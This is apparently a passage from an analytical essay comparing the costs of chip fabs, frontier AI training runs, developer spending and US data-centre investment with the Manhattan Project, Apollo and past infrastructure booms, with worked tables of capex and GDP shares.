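Terafab will show whether money is enough for a new firm to enter advanced chipmaking. Its backers plan to spend more than twice the price of a normal fab on the first phases, and Intel has joined the project. Yet by October 2026 TSMC was also discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant they shared. BCG expects established chipmakers to build fabs faster and more cheaply than newcomers because they have experienced staff and suppliers. A new firm would therefore have to spend more than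 the price of a fab, perhaps much more, but no firm has entered recently enough to show how much.

### Capex as a share of revenue

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capex in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026). For 2026 it first planned $52 billion to $56 billion, then raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. About 70 to 80 per cent of the budget is for advanced processes, and most of the rest is for packaging, testing and older or specialised types of chip. In October TSMC left the budget unchanged but raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That implies revenue of about $176 billion.

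The table sets these figures beside the 2025 accounts of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, the hyperscalers whose financial years match TSMC's.

| Company | Year | Capex | Revenue | Capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122.4 billion | 33% |
| TSMC | 2026 (forecast) | $60–64 billion | About $176 billion | 34–36% |
| Meta | 2025 | $72 billion | $201 billion | 36% |
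| Alphabet | 2025 | $91 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Amazon | 2025 | $131 billion | $717 billion | 18% |

In 2025, only Meta was more capital-intensive than TSMC by this measure. Amazon's ratio is low partly because its retail business brings in a lot of revenue for the capital it uses, which hides how capital-intensive its data centres are.

The hyperscalers are quickly catching up with TSMC in capex as a share of revenue. For 2026, Alphabet planned at least $175 billion of capex and Meta at least $115 billion. To hold capex to 35 per cent of revenue, Alphabet would have to increase its revenue by about a quarter in a year and Meta by nearly two-thirds. Meta's ratio will almost certainly end the year well above TSMC's, and Alphabet's probably will too.

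TSMC is also taking more risk than its steady ratio of capex to sales suggests. Wei said in January that the year's capex would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and little in 2027. The ratio therefore divides spending on future chips by sales of chips from older fabs, and TSMC can hold it at about a third only because those sales are growing so fast. If demand fell, TSMC would already be building the new fabs.

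### Paying again for each generation

TSMC has spent nearly $240 billion on expanding capacity in the last ten years, by Tom's Hardware's count, while Apollo cost about $190 billion in 2025 dollars, adjusted by the GDP price index. TSMC's capital spending in 2025 alone was more than the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, about $32 billion on the same basis. It was also over 4 per cent of Taiwan's GDP, ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share of American GDP, although TSMC spent some of the money abroad and much of it on imported machines.

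Customers pay for nearly all of this. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC's operations brought in about NT$920 billion in cash, more than twice its capex of NT$443 billion. Governments contribute a small share. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona, or 4 per cent of the $165 billion plan. TSMC can keep spending for as long as people keep buying chips, unlike Apollo, which Congress could end by declining to fund it.

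A chipmaker can reuse some of its equipment from one generation to the next. TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses 85 to 90 per cent of the tools from its 5-nanometre process, so the company is converting some older lines instead of building new ones. Older processes also keep earning money. The 5- and 7-nanometre generations still supplied 38 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

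A chipmaker has to keep spending to stay at the leading edge, whereas the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford stayed useful whatever other countries built. GlobalFoundries skipped the 7-nanometre generation and has not made leading-edge logic chips since, though it still runs fabs and sells other chips.

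## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

A single training run costs far less than a chip factory. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that xAI's training run for Grok 4 in 2025 cost $500 million, the highest public estimate for any run. A leading-edge fab costs at least $20 billion. But the Grok 4 estimate covers only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is on course to spend about $50 billion in total in 2026.

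People use "the cost of training" for at least four different sums:

- the final run, amortised: electricity, plus the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up
- the purchase price of the cluster, meaning all the chips, servers and networking that the run needs
- a year's research compute, including experiments, failed runs and the final runs themselves
- the developer's total spending in a year, which adds staff, sales and the cost of serving customers

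### One run, step by step

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the price of the hardware and estimates how much of that value a training run uses up. The table applies this method to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. OpenAI hasn't published the number of chips, so the count here comes from the paper's estimate that the whole cluster cost $800 million. Three inputs are assumptions: the chips ran at a third of their top speed, each chip and its share of the server drew 0.8 kilowatts at full load, and electricity cost 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

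| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one Nvidia A100 chip in 2020 | | $15,000 |
| Add the rest of the server | × 1.66 | $24,900 |
| Add the network between servers | ÷ 0.81 | $30,700 per chip |
| Number of chips | $800 million ÷ $30,700 | 26,000 |
| Value when the run began, 1.75 years later | $30,700 × 0.57 | $17,500 per chip |
| Chip time | 2.1 × 10^25 operations ÷ 1.04 × 10^14 a second | 6,400 chip-years, or 90 days |
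| Value lost during the run | $17,500 × 6,400 × 0.32 | $36 million |
| Electricity | 37 million kWh × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Total | | $39 million |

The network step divides by 0.81 because networking makes up about 19 per cent of a cluster's cost. The 0.57 and the 0.32 both come from depreciation. Chips lose value because new ones do more calculation for the same money every year, and the study sets the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is therefore worth 10^−0.14, or 72 per cent, of its value a year earlier, and 57 per cent of its original price after 1.75 years. For a run much shorter than a year, the chip loses close to 0.14 × ln 10 = 0.32 of its value at the start of the run for each year of use.

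The electricity estimate assumes that chips draw about 75 per cent of their maximum power on average, and adds 10 per cent for cooling and power distribution.

The study puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million. This is a twentieth of the cluster's purchase price, because the owner could still use the hardware for other work after the training run.

Developing a model also requires experiments and people. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes, in total, between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put their total at roughly twice the largest run. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate a hardware cost of $90 million over the whole development.

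The estimates of staff costs are rougher. The study multiplies the number of people credited on a model by the share of their time they spent on it (a median of 20 per cent in most cases) and by their annual pay (a median of $330,000, including equity). GPT-4 had 284 credited contributors, so its staff cost comes to about $19 million a year. Across the four models the study examined this way, hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. If GPT-4's shares were within these ranges, it cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

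### How far to trust the estimates

For models trained on chips with a market price, Cottier and colleagues give their amortised cost estimates a 90 per cent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure. For GPT-4, that is $12 million to $160 million.

The method could be checked against only two models, and its estimates were too low both times. The final run of BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, cost about $1.2 million, judging by the project's budget and energy use, but the method gives $0.9 million. OPT-175B's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, but the method gives $0.7 million. This may be partly because the method leaves out the data-centre building, its staff and interest on loans.

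The study's alternative method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price. It gives figures about twice as high on average, and came much closer for OPT-175B, at $1.5 million. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised figure because large developers own their chips or get discounts. For a developer that rents, though, the true cost is probably between the two.

### Has a run passed $1 billion?

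The growth rate is more certain than any single cost, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change it. Among 41 models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out, the amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months. Using rental prices instead gives a factor of 2.5. Leaving out Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess because Google has never sold them, raises it to about 3. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a shorter account by the same team, covers 45 models and also finds a factor of 2.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

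GPT-4 cost $40 million to train in March 2023. Growth of 2.4 times a year from that figure gives about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, which is why the study forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by then. The 90 per cent interval for the growth rate gives a range of $560 million to $2.3 billion, so the date was only approximate.

Epoch AI's table of costs, in 2023 dollars, shows the path since GPT-3:

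| Model | Published | Training compute (operations) | Final run, amortised | Cost per 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $1.9 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $1.0 million |

Computing got cheaper throughout, but developers bought so much more of it that training costs rose. Training Grok 4 took 24 times as many operations as training GPT-4 and cost about 12 times as much.

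Grok 4 cost more than the trend predicts for July 2025, which is only about $300 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest of Epoch AI's estimates at each date. By July 2026 that figure had hardly changed in a year and was still roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, whereas the trend would have reached about $740 million.

This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers have become more secretive. Epoch AI's table includes only one model published after August 2024, Grok 4, and no Claude models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Some developer has probably passed $1 billion by now without announcing it, but no public estimate confirms this.

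### What the cluster costs

Cottier and colleagues find that the purchase price of the hardware is ten to a hundred times the amortised cost of the training run. They suggest using the purchase price to judge barriers to entry and financial risk, and the amortised cost to judge the economics of training over a longer period.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre bought today at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. On the assumptions used above, GPT-4's cluster drew about 23 megawatts, so its $800 million cost works out at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, excluding the building. The cost per gigawatt has therefore changed little, and clusters cost more mainly because they are bigger. No public estimate yet shows a single training run using a full gigawatt. If the study's trend in power use continues, the first will come in 2028.

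A developer can also rent computing capacity. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to supply Anthropic with capacity from two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Renting lowers the entry cost for a developer that needs a cluster for only a few months. But almost no one could afford rent of $15 billion a year, and somebody still had to pay for the buildings and chips.

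### What a year of research costs

Outsiders long relied on leaks to estimate what frontier developers spend. Epoch AI, for example, based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on press reports of company projections. Anthropic gave better figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Research compute therefore cost at least about $4.5 billion. If everything not used for customers was research, it cost at least about $6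 billion.

Anthropic has not published the cost of any single run, but one as expensive as Grok 4's would account for between a twelfth and a ninth of those six months of research compute. Even with three such runs, most of the money would have gone to other things. Low headline costs for a final run, such as DeepSeek's, leave out this other spending.

That money pays for experiments that show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that research needs both people with ideas worth testing and the compute to test them. In one model he uses, from Ryan Greenblatt, progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling the compute with the same research labour speeds up progress by 37 per cent. The exponents are a modelling choice, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on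 them. He concludes that regulation should restrict research compute. A limit on the size of individual training runs would leave most research compute unrestricted.

Anthropic's spending on all compute and infrastructure rose again in the third quarter, to nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3 times a year. Both companies' rates are above the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found for single training runs, so the final run may be a shrinking share of compute spending, although the data from Cottier and colleagues end in 2023.

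If Anthropic spends only as much on compute in the fourth quarter as in the third, its compute bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion. Research would account for at least $14 billion of that if its share stays the same as in the first half. That share may have fallen, because the third quarter included $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra, and some of that may have gone to meeting customer demand.

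Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This covers both research and serving users. If OpenAI divides its compute as Anthropic does, more than $25 billion would go to research, but the two companies' businesses differ enough that this is only a guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, which would show OpenAI's actual split.

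### What a developer spends in total

Running Anthropic cost $17 billion in the first half of 2026, the sum of its $16.3 billion revenue and $0.7 billion operating loss. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of spending because about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company did. No cash left the company for this charge (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

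The third quarter alone cost slightly more than that, about $17.4 billion. Anthropic told investors that its revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, and Sacra's figure for the nine-month operating loss implies that the company lost about $0.6 billion in the quarter. If the fourth quarter costs the same, Anthropic will have spent about $52 billion in 2026. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

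Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on compute in the first half, while TSMC puts about a third of its revenue into capex. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic rents much of its hardware and its bill includes the owners' electricity and profit. Still, developing AI seems to need at least as much capital per dollar of sales as making the chips, even when another company provides that capital.

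Anthropic's own entry cost was surprisingly low, however. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. By this rough measure, it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money, less than the price of one leading-edge fab, because customers had paid for the rest of its spending. A newcomer would have to buy compute on today's scale before it had such customers.

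### Set against the Manhattan Project

The table shows each sum as a share of US GDP, using figures of about $26 trillion for 2022, $31 trillion for 2025 and $32 trillion for 2026.

| Quantity | Example | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised | GPT-4, 2022 | $40 million | 0.00015% |
| Final run, amortised | Grok 4, 2025 | $500 million | 0.0016% |
| Purchase price of cluster | GPT-4, 2022 | $800 million | 0.003% |
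| Purchase price of cluster | One-gigawatt data centre, 2026 | $38 billion | 0.12% |
| Research compute in a year | Anthropic, 2026 | $14 billion or more | 0.04% or more |
| Total spending in a year | OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.11% |
| Total spending in a year | Anthropic, 2026 | About $52 billion | 0.16% |
| *For comparison* | *Manhattan Project, 1944* | *$0.9 billion* | *0.4%* |

The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. Research compute includes the final runs, and total spending includes research compute. A cluster's purchase price is a one-off sum, which its owner may pay over two or more years.

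Manhattan Project spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, roughly 250 times the share spent on Grok 4's training run. If training costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, a single run will reach 0.4 per cent of today's GDP in late 2031.

The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion included the plants, the research and the enrichment methods that worked badly, so it should not be compared with the cost of a single training run. Counting only an amortised final run is like counting only the wear on the Oak Ridge machines while they enriched the uranium for one bomb. The closest match is spending on research compute and the staff who use it, which for Anthropic comes to well under half of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

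OpenAI's spending may come closer to the Manhattan Project's as a share of GDP. Compute made up about half of its costs in 2025. If that holds in 2026, its $50 billion of compute implies total spending of around $100 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. That is probably too high, since its compute budget has tripled and its other costs may not have kept up. Much of the money would also go on serving users, and the bomb programme had no equivalent expense.

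Anthropic has signed contracts that could push its spending above the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Parekh counts about $800 billion of compute commitments in the prospectus. About $161 billion of that is for five-year leases on systems built around Google's chips. If the rest also ran for five years, Anthropic would pay an average of $160 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of 2026 GDP. The actual share would be lower if the other contracts last longer or the economy grows quickly. Some of the capacity will also serve customers. For now, only the industry's combined capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year, is clearly larger in scale than the Manhattan Project.

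## How large is data-centre spending as a share of GDP, and is the comparison fair?

American spending on data centres will be between 1.3 and 2 per cent of GDP in 2026, depending on which companies are included and how much of their spending counts as AI. That is three to five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Published estimates range more widely, from 0.8 to 3.63 per cent. The lowest measures what the AI boom had added to American investment by early 2026, and the highest is a projected average for the years up to 2032.

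### What the estimates count

Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), which draws mainly on national statistics, estimates that AI-related investment was about 0.8 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 per cent, up from an average of 0.7 per cent from 2015 to 2022. Both figures cover private investment inside the United States, so they leave out a data centre that an American company builds in Ireland.

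To separate AI from ordinary computing, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and attributes any spending above that trend to AI. It then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment. Most of that estimate comes from the worldwide market for data-centre Ethernet switches, about $36 billion a year, of which it assigns 70 per cent, or $25 billion, to the United States. This is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of GDP, so even a large error in it would hardly change the total.

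The trend is a weaker step because companies may have bought more office computers than it implies, or fewer in order to pay for AI. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that this kind of baseline becomes less reliable over time.

Other estimates start from company accounts. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion for 2025, or 1.2 per cent of US GDP. That percentage compares worldwide spending with American GDP, and the spending includes Amazon's warehouses. The total is also slightly too low for the calendar year, because Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years ended in mid-2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the same five companies' capex above $400 billion, which is at least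 1.3 per cent of GDP and could easily be 1.4 per cent.

Capex also excludes data centres that the hyperscalers lease. Soto and colleagues expect this gap to grow. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion of capex in 2025 at xAI and four smaller companies that own data centres.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63 per cent is a projection for the United States alone, covering buildings, power infrastructure and computing equipment.

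| Estimate | Share of US GDP | Period | Where | AI only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, AI-related | 0.8% | First quarter of 2026, actual | US | Yes, spending above trend |
| Juniewicz, all computing | 1.5% | First quarter of 2026, actual | US | No |
| Wachter and Wachter | 1.2% | 2025, actual | Worldwide | No |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2.4% | 2026, forecast | Worldwide | No |
| Wachter and Wachter | 3.4% | 2027, estimate | Worldwide | No |
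| Van Nieuwerburgh | 3.63% | 2025–2032, projected average | US | Mostly |

The 2027 figure is especially uncertain because no company had published a capex plan for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from contracts and other disclosures.

These shares measure spending, not AI's contribution to GDP. An imported $100,000 server adds $100,000 to investment, but national accountants then subtract the same amount as imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) makes this point about the third quarter of 2026, when AI investment boomed but much of it went on imported goods. The ratio is still useful for measuring how much a country is committing, since someone has to pay for the server wherever it was made.

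### Working out the figure for 2026

The four largest spenders planned about $740 billion of capex for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Converting that to a share of GDP requires a current GDP figure and an estimate of how much of the money stays in the United States.

GDP was $31.1 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. Before adjusting for inflation, it grew at an annual rate of 8.0 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the second estimate by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), and 6.2 per cent in the third, according to the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If it grew at an annual rate of 5 per cent in the two quarters before those, GDP had reached about $33 trillion by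 the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI uses 70 per cent as the approximate American share of hyperscaler capex. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share of the worldwide build-out at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. The calculation is then:

*$740 billion ÷ $33 trillion = 2.2%*

*2.2% × 0.70 to 0.75 = 1.6% to 1.7%*

Some of this spending would have happened without the AI boom, so the last column of the table subtracts the $150 billion that the same four companies spent in 2022.

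| Company | 2026 plan | Share of GDP, worldwide | US part only | US part, above 2022 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.67% | 0.47–0.50% | 0.33–0.35% |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 0.62% | 0.43–0.47% | 0.37–0.40% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.52% | 0.36–0.39% | 0.31–0.33% |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 0.44% | 0.31–0.33% | 0.24–0.26% |
| Total | $740 billion | 2.2% | 1.6–1.7% | 1.3% |

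The table assumes the same American share for all four companies, which can't be exactly right. The 2022 level is also an imperfect measure of spending without AI, because some of the money in 2022 already went to AI and some of the increase since then has gone to warehouses.

Adding Oracle's $65 billion and at least $38 billion from the smaller companies raises the domestic total to 1.8 or 1.9 per cent of GDP. The research firm TS Lombard forecasts a similar share, about 2 per cent, and expects over 80 per cent of an $800 billion world total to go to the United States (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). The Carnegie Endowment also gives about 2 per cent of US GDP, but its figure of $670 billion for spending by American companies includes what they spend abroad.

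Even the 1.3 per cent is well above Epoch AI's 0.8 per cent, partly because the lower figure describes the first quarter and spending has risen since. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, which is about 8 per cent over three months. Capex also includes land and other purchases that Epoch AI doesn't count.

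### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh builds his projection from the cost of a single 200-megawatt campus. Of every 1.2 watts the campus draws, one reaches the computers and the rest goes mainly on cooling, which leaves about 167 megawatts for computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power around 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other computing equipment brings the total to $5.6 billion.

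| Item | Cost of a 200-megawatt campus | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Data-centre facility | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | 100% |

Five of these campuses make a gigawatt, so a gigawatt costs $41 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion is close to this.

In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the same $5.6 billion for equipment differently, by assuming that AI chips took up 70 per cent of the capacity and cost $40 million per megawatt. The match is a little too exact to count as independent confirmation.

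Announced prices for data centres can be much lower than the full cost because they leave out the chips. Meta's Hyperion project, for example, has about two gigawatts of capacity and a stated cost of around $30 billion, or about $15 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply $13 billion per gigawatt for the facility and power infrastructure alone, so Hyperion's price probably includes few or no chips.

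### From 2.8 to 3.63 per cent in six months

In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the American data-centre build-out would average 2.8 per cent of GDP a year. By September he had raised this to 3.63 per cent, even though the cost of a gigawatt had not changed and he now expected less capacity to be finished by 2032.

The March calculation multiplied 200 gigawatts of announced and planned capacity by $41 billion per gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion. It spread this evenly over eight years, with GDP assumed to grow by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. The September version has 183 gigawatts finished by 2032, costing about $7.5 trillion. It also includes $2.8 trillion that companies will spend by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts due to open later, a little under 60 per cent of what those projects will eventually cost. The total is $10.3 trillion.

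| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished by 2032 | 200 gigawatts, $8.2 trillion | 183 gigawatts, about $7.5 trillion |
| Spending by 2032 on later projects | Not counted | About $2.8 trillion |
| Total | $8.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| Average share of GDP | 2.8% | 3.63% |

With the March assumption about growth, $10.3 trillion would average 3.5 per cent of GDP. Growth of about 4 per cent gives 3.63 per cent, so the September version probably also assumes slower growth. Counting unfinished projects is reasonable, since companies pay for buildings before they open. But most of the change comes from what he counts, and very little comes from new information about the pace of building.

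The $10.3 trillion projection, which EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes as the paper's central case, also relies on companies carrying out their plans. In March the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds and another 36 gigawatts under construction. Even on a generous count, spending in 2025 and 2026 together will be about $1 trillion. Spending in the other six years would have to average around $1.5 trillion a year, or 4 per cent of GDP, which is more than twice the current rate.

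Still, at least one forecast that looked extreme has turned out too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecast about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027. The five hyperscalers plan to spend about $800 billion in 2026, $650 billion more than they spent in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion into data centres this year. Spending is therefore up to a year ahead of his forecast. He may also have underestimated what the money would buy. Using newer data, Berg and Ho calculated in 2025 that a data centre of the size he expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had thought.

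### Railways, roads and cables

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were small next to the largest American building booms. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives these averages:

| Boom | Years | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The four largest companies' AI spending in 2026, at 1.6 to 1.7 per cent of GDP, is about level with spending on the highways and below spending on the railroads. The claim that AI will be the largest of these booms depends on projected spending.

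The choice of years greatly affects the comparison. The railroad average covers 26 years, including slumps, while the AI projection covers eight years, starting after the boom had begun. American railroad investment was 2.5 per cent of GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.9 per cent in the 1850s, according to a working paper quoted by tripletao, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Investment must have been a higher share of GDP than that in the best eight years.

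How much higher is unclear. Paul Kedrosky, an investor quoted by Willison (2025), estimated in July 2025 that AI data-centre spending, as a share of GDP, was around 20 per cent of the railroads' peak. If AI was then at 1.2 per cent of GDP, the railroads peaked at about 6 per cent. The comment that tripletao was answering put the peak at 20 per cent of GDP, without citing a source. That figure may be a garbled version of Kedrosky's estimate, and it is hard to believe given the averages.

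The dot-com figures have the same problem. Van Nieuwerburgh's telecoms average is 0.8 per cent, but Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecoms cycle at about 1.5 per cent. Toby Nangle of the Financial Times put the AI boom at about 1 per cent of GDP and called that roughly half the dot-com boom's share, which implies about 2 per cent for the dot-com boom. AI spending can therefore look larger or smaller than spending in the 1990s, depending on whether the comparison uses an average, a peak or a wider definition of the boom.

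### One project or many firms?

The AI total combines the spending of competing companies, whereas the Manhattan Project had one budget and one commander. The total can be compared with spending in the railroad boom, when rival companies also built overlapping networks. It would be fairer to compare the Manhattan Project with the spending of one AI company.

Four companies are each spending on roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project. Amazon's and Alphabet's spending inside the United States will each exceed 0.4 per cent of GDP in 2026, and Microsoft's will come close. After subtracting 2022 levels, Alphabet's spending is still about equal to the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and the other three companies are each between 0.24 and 0.35 per cent.

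However, each of the four companies has several goals. They rent computing power to thousands of customers and run search engines, shops and social networks on the same kinds of machines. Frontier developers such as Anthropic use part of this capacity, so adding the developers' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capex would count some chips twice.

### Chips and railways wear out at different speeds

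Kedrosky's main objection to the railroad comparison was that data centres don't last as long: "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". They need new chips every few years to stay competitive, so less of each year's spending goes into assets that last.

Suppose one country spends 2.4 per cent of GDP a year on railways for eight years, and another spends 3.63 per cent on data centres. GDP stays the same. The railways lose value evenly over 50 years, and the data-centre buildings and power connections over 30 years. Computing equipment makes up 68 per cent of data-centre spending and loses its value over four years, the period Berg and Ho use for AI chips.

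At the end of the eighth year, the equipment bought that year is worth its full price. Equipment bought one year earlier is worth three-quarters of its price, two years earlier a half, and three years earlier a quarter. Anything older is worth nothing. The second country therefore owns equipment worth 2.5 years of spending, and more years of buying at the same rate would not raise that total.

| Share of one year's GDP | Railways | Data centres |
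|---|---|---|
| Spent over eight years | 19% | 29% |
| Value left in buildings, track and power | 18% | 8% |
| Value left in computing equipment | – | 6% |
| Total value left | 18% | 14% |

The data-centre country spent 50% more than the other country but ended up with less value. If chips kept some value for seven years, the two countries would finish about level, so the result depends on a disputed assumption about how long chips keep their value. Spending that rises over time, as AI spending has, would also leave more value at the end because more of the equipment would be new.

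This makes gross spending a poor guide to how much lasting infrastructure AI will leave, but a better guide to what it costs a company to stay competitive. A company that stops buying chips can keep running its old ones, but competitors with newer chips will get more computing from each watt and each dollar. AI spending is closer to Apollo's than to the Manhattan Project's in that less of what it buys lasts.

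### Investors' money and taxpayers' money

Unlike the Manhattan Project, data centres bring in revenue. If customers pay enough, spending the same share of GDP on them is a smaller sacrifice; otherwise, investors lose money. Wachter and Wachter argue that the hyperscalers risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capital spending. In their model, the investment expected through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. The Manhattan Project's budget doesn't support a similar inference because it wasn't based on expected profits.

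The hyperscalers have mostly paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, but that is changing. Their combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 it will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its research, expects this to happen in the third quarter.

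Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers will need for extra computing from 2025 to 2028. Meta, for example, sold 80 per cent of its stake in Hyperion. Lenders like these projects because large companies with good credit sign long leases. Loans secured on the chips are riskier, since a chip may be worth very little by the time a borrower defaults.

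A government can keep funding a project that loses money for as long as voters or generals want it, while private spending could fall quickly if revenue disappoints. A forecast that extends today's growth to 2032 assumes this won't happen. But investors can supply far more money than legislators would. No peacetime Congress has given a single technology project close to 1.6 per cent of GDP in a year, except for the interstate highways, which served voters in every state.

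Taxpayers cover part of the cost of private data centres because state and local governments exempt the equipment from sales taxes. Private spending can also take resources from other uses without any government order. Rainey reports that homebuilding fell in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres drew resources away from it.

### What could a national project train?

Using two methods, Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project with the budget share NASA had during Apollo could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. This is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times the estimated compute for Grok 4.

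The first starts from the money. NASA's 0.8 per cent of GDP would be $244 billion a year, spent for three years.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget | $244 billion × 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years, with chips 30% better value each year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | Equal to $779 billion at 2025 chip prices |
| Combined top speed | × 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 a second |
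| Run for 100 days at 40% of top speed | × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 operations |
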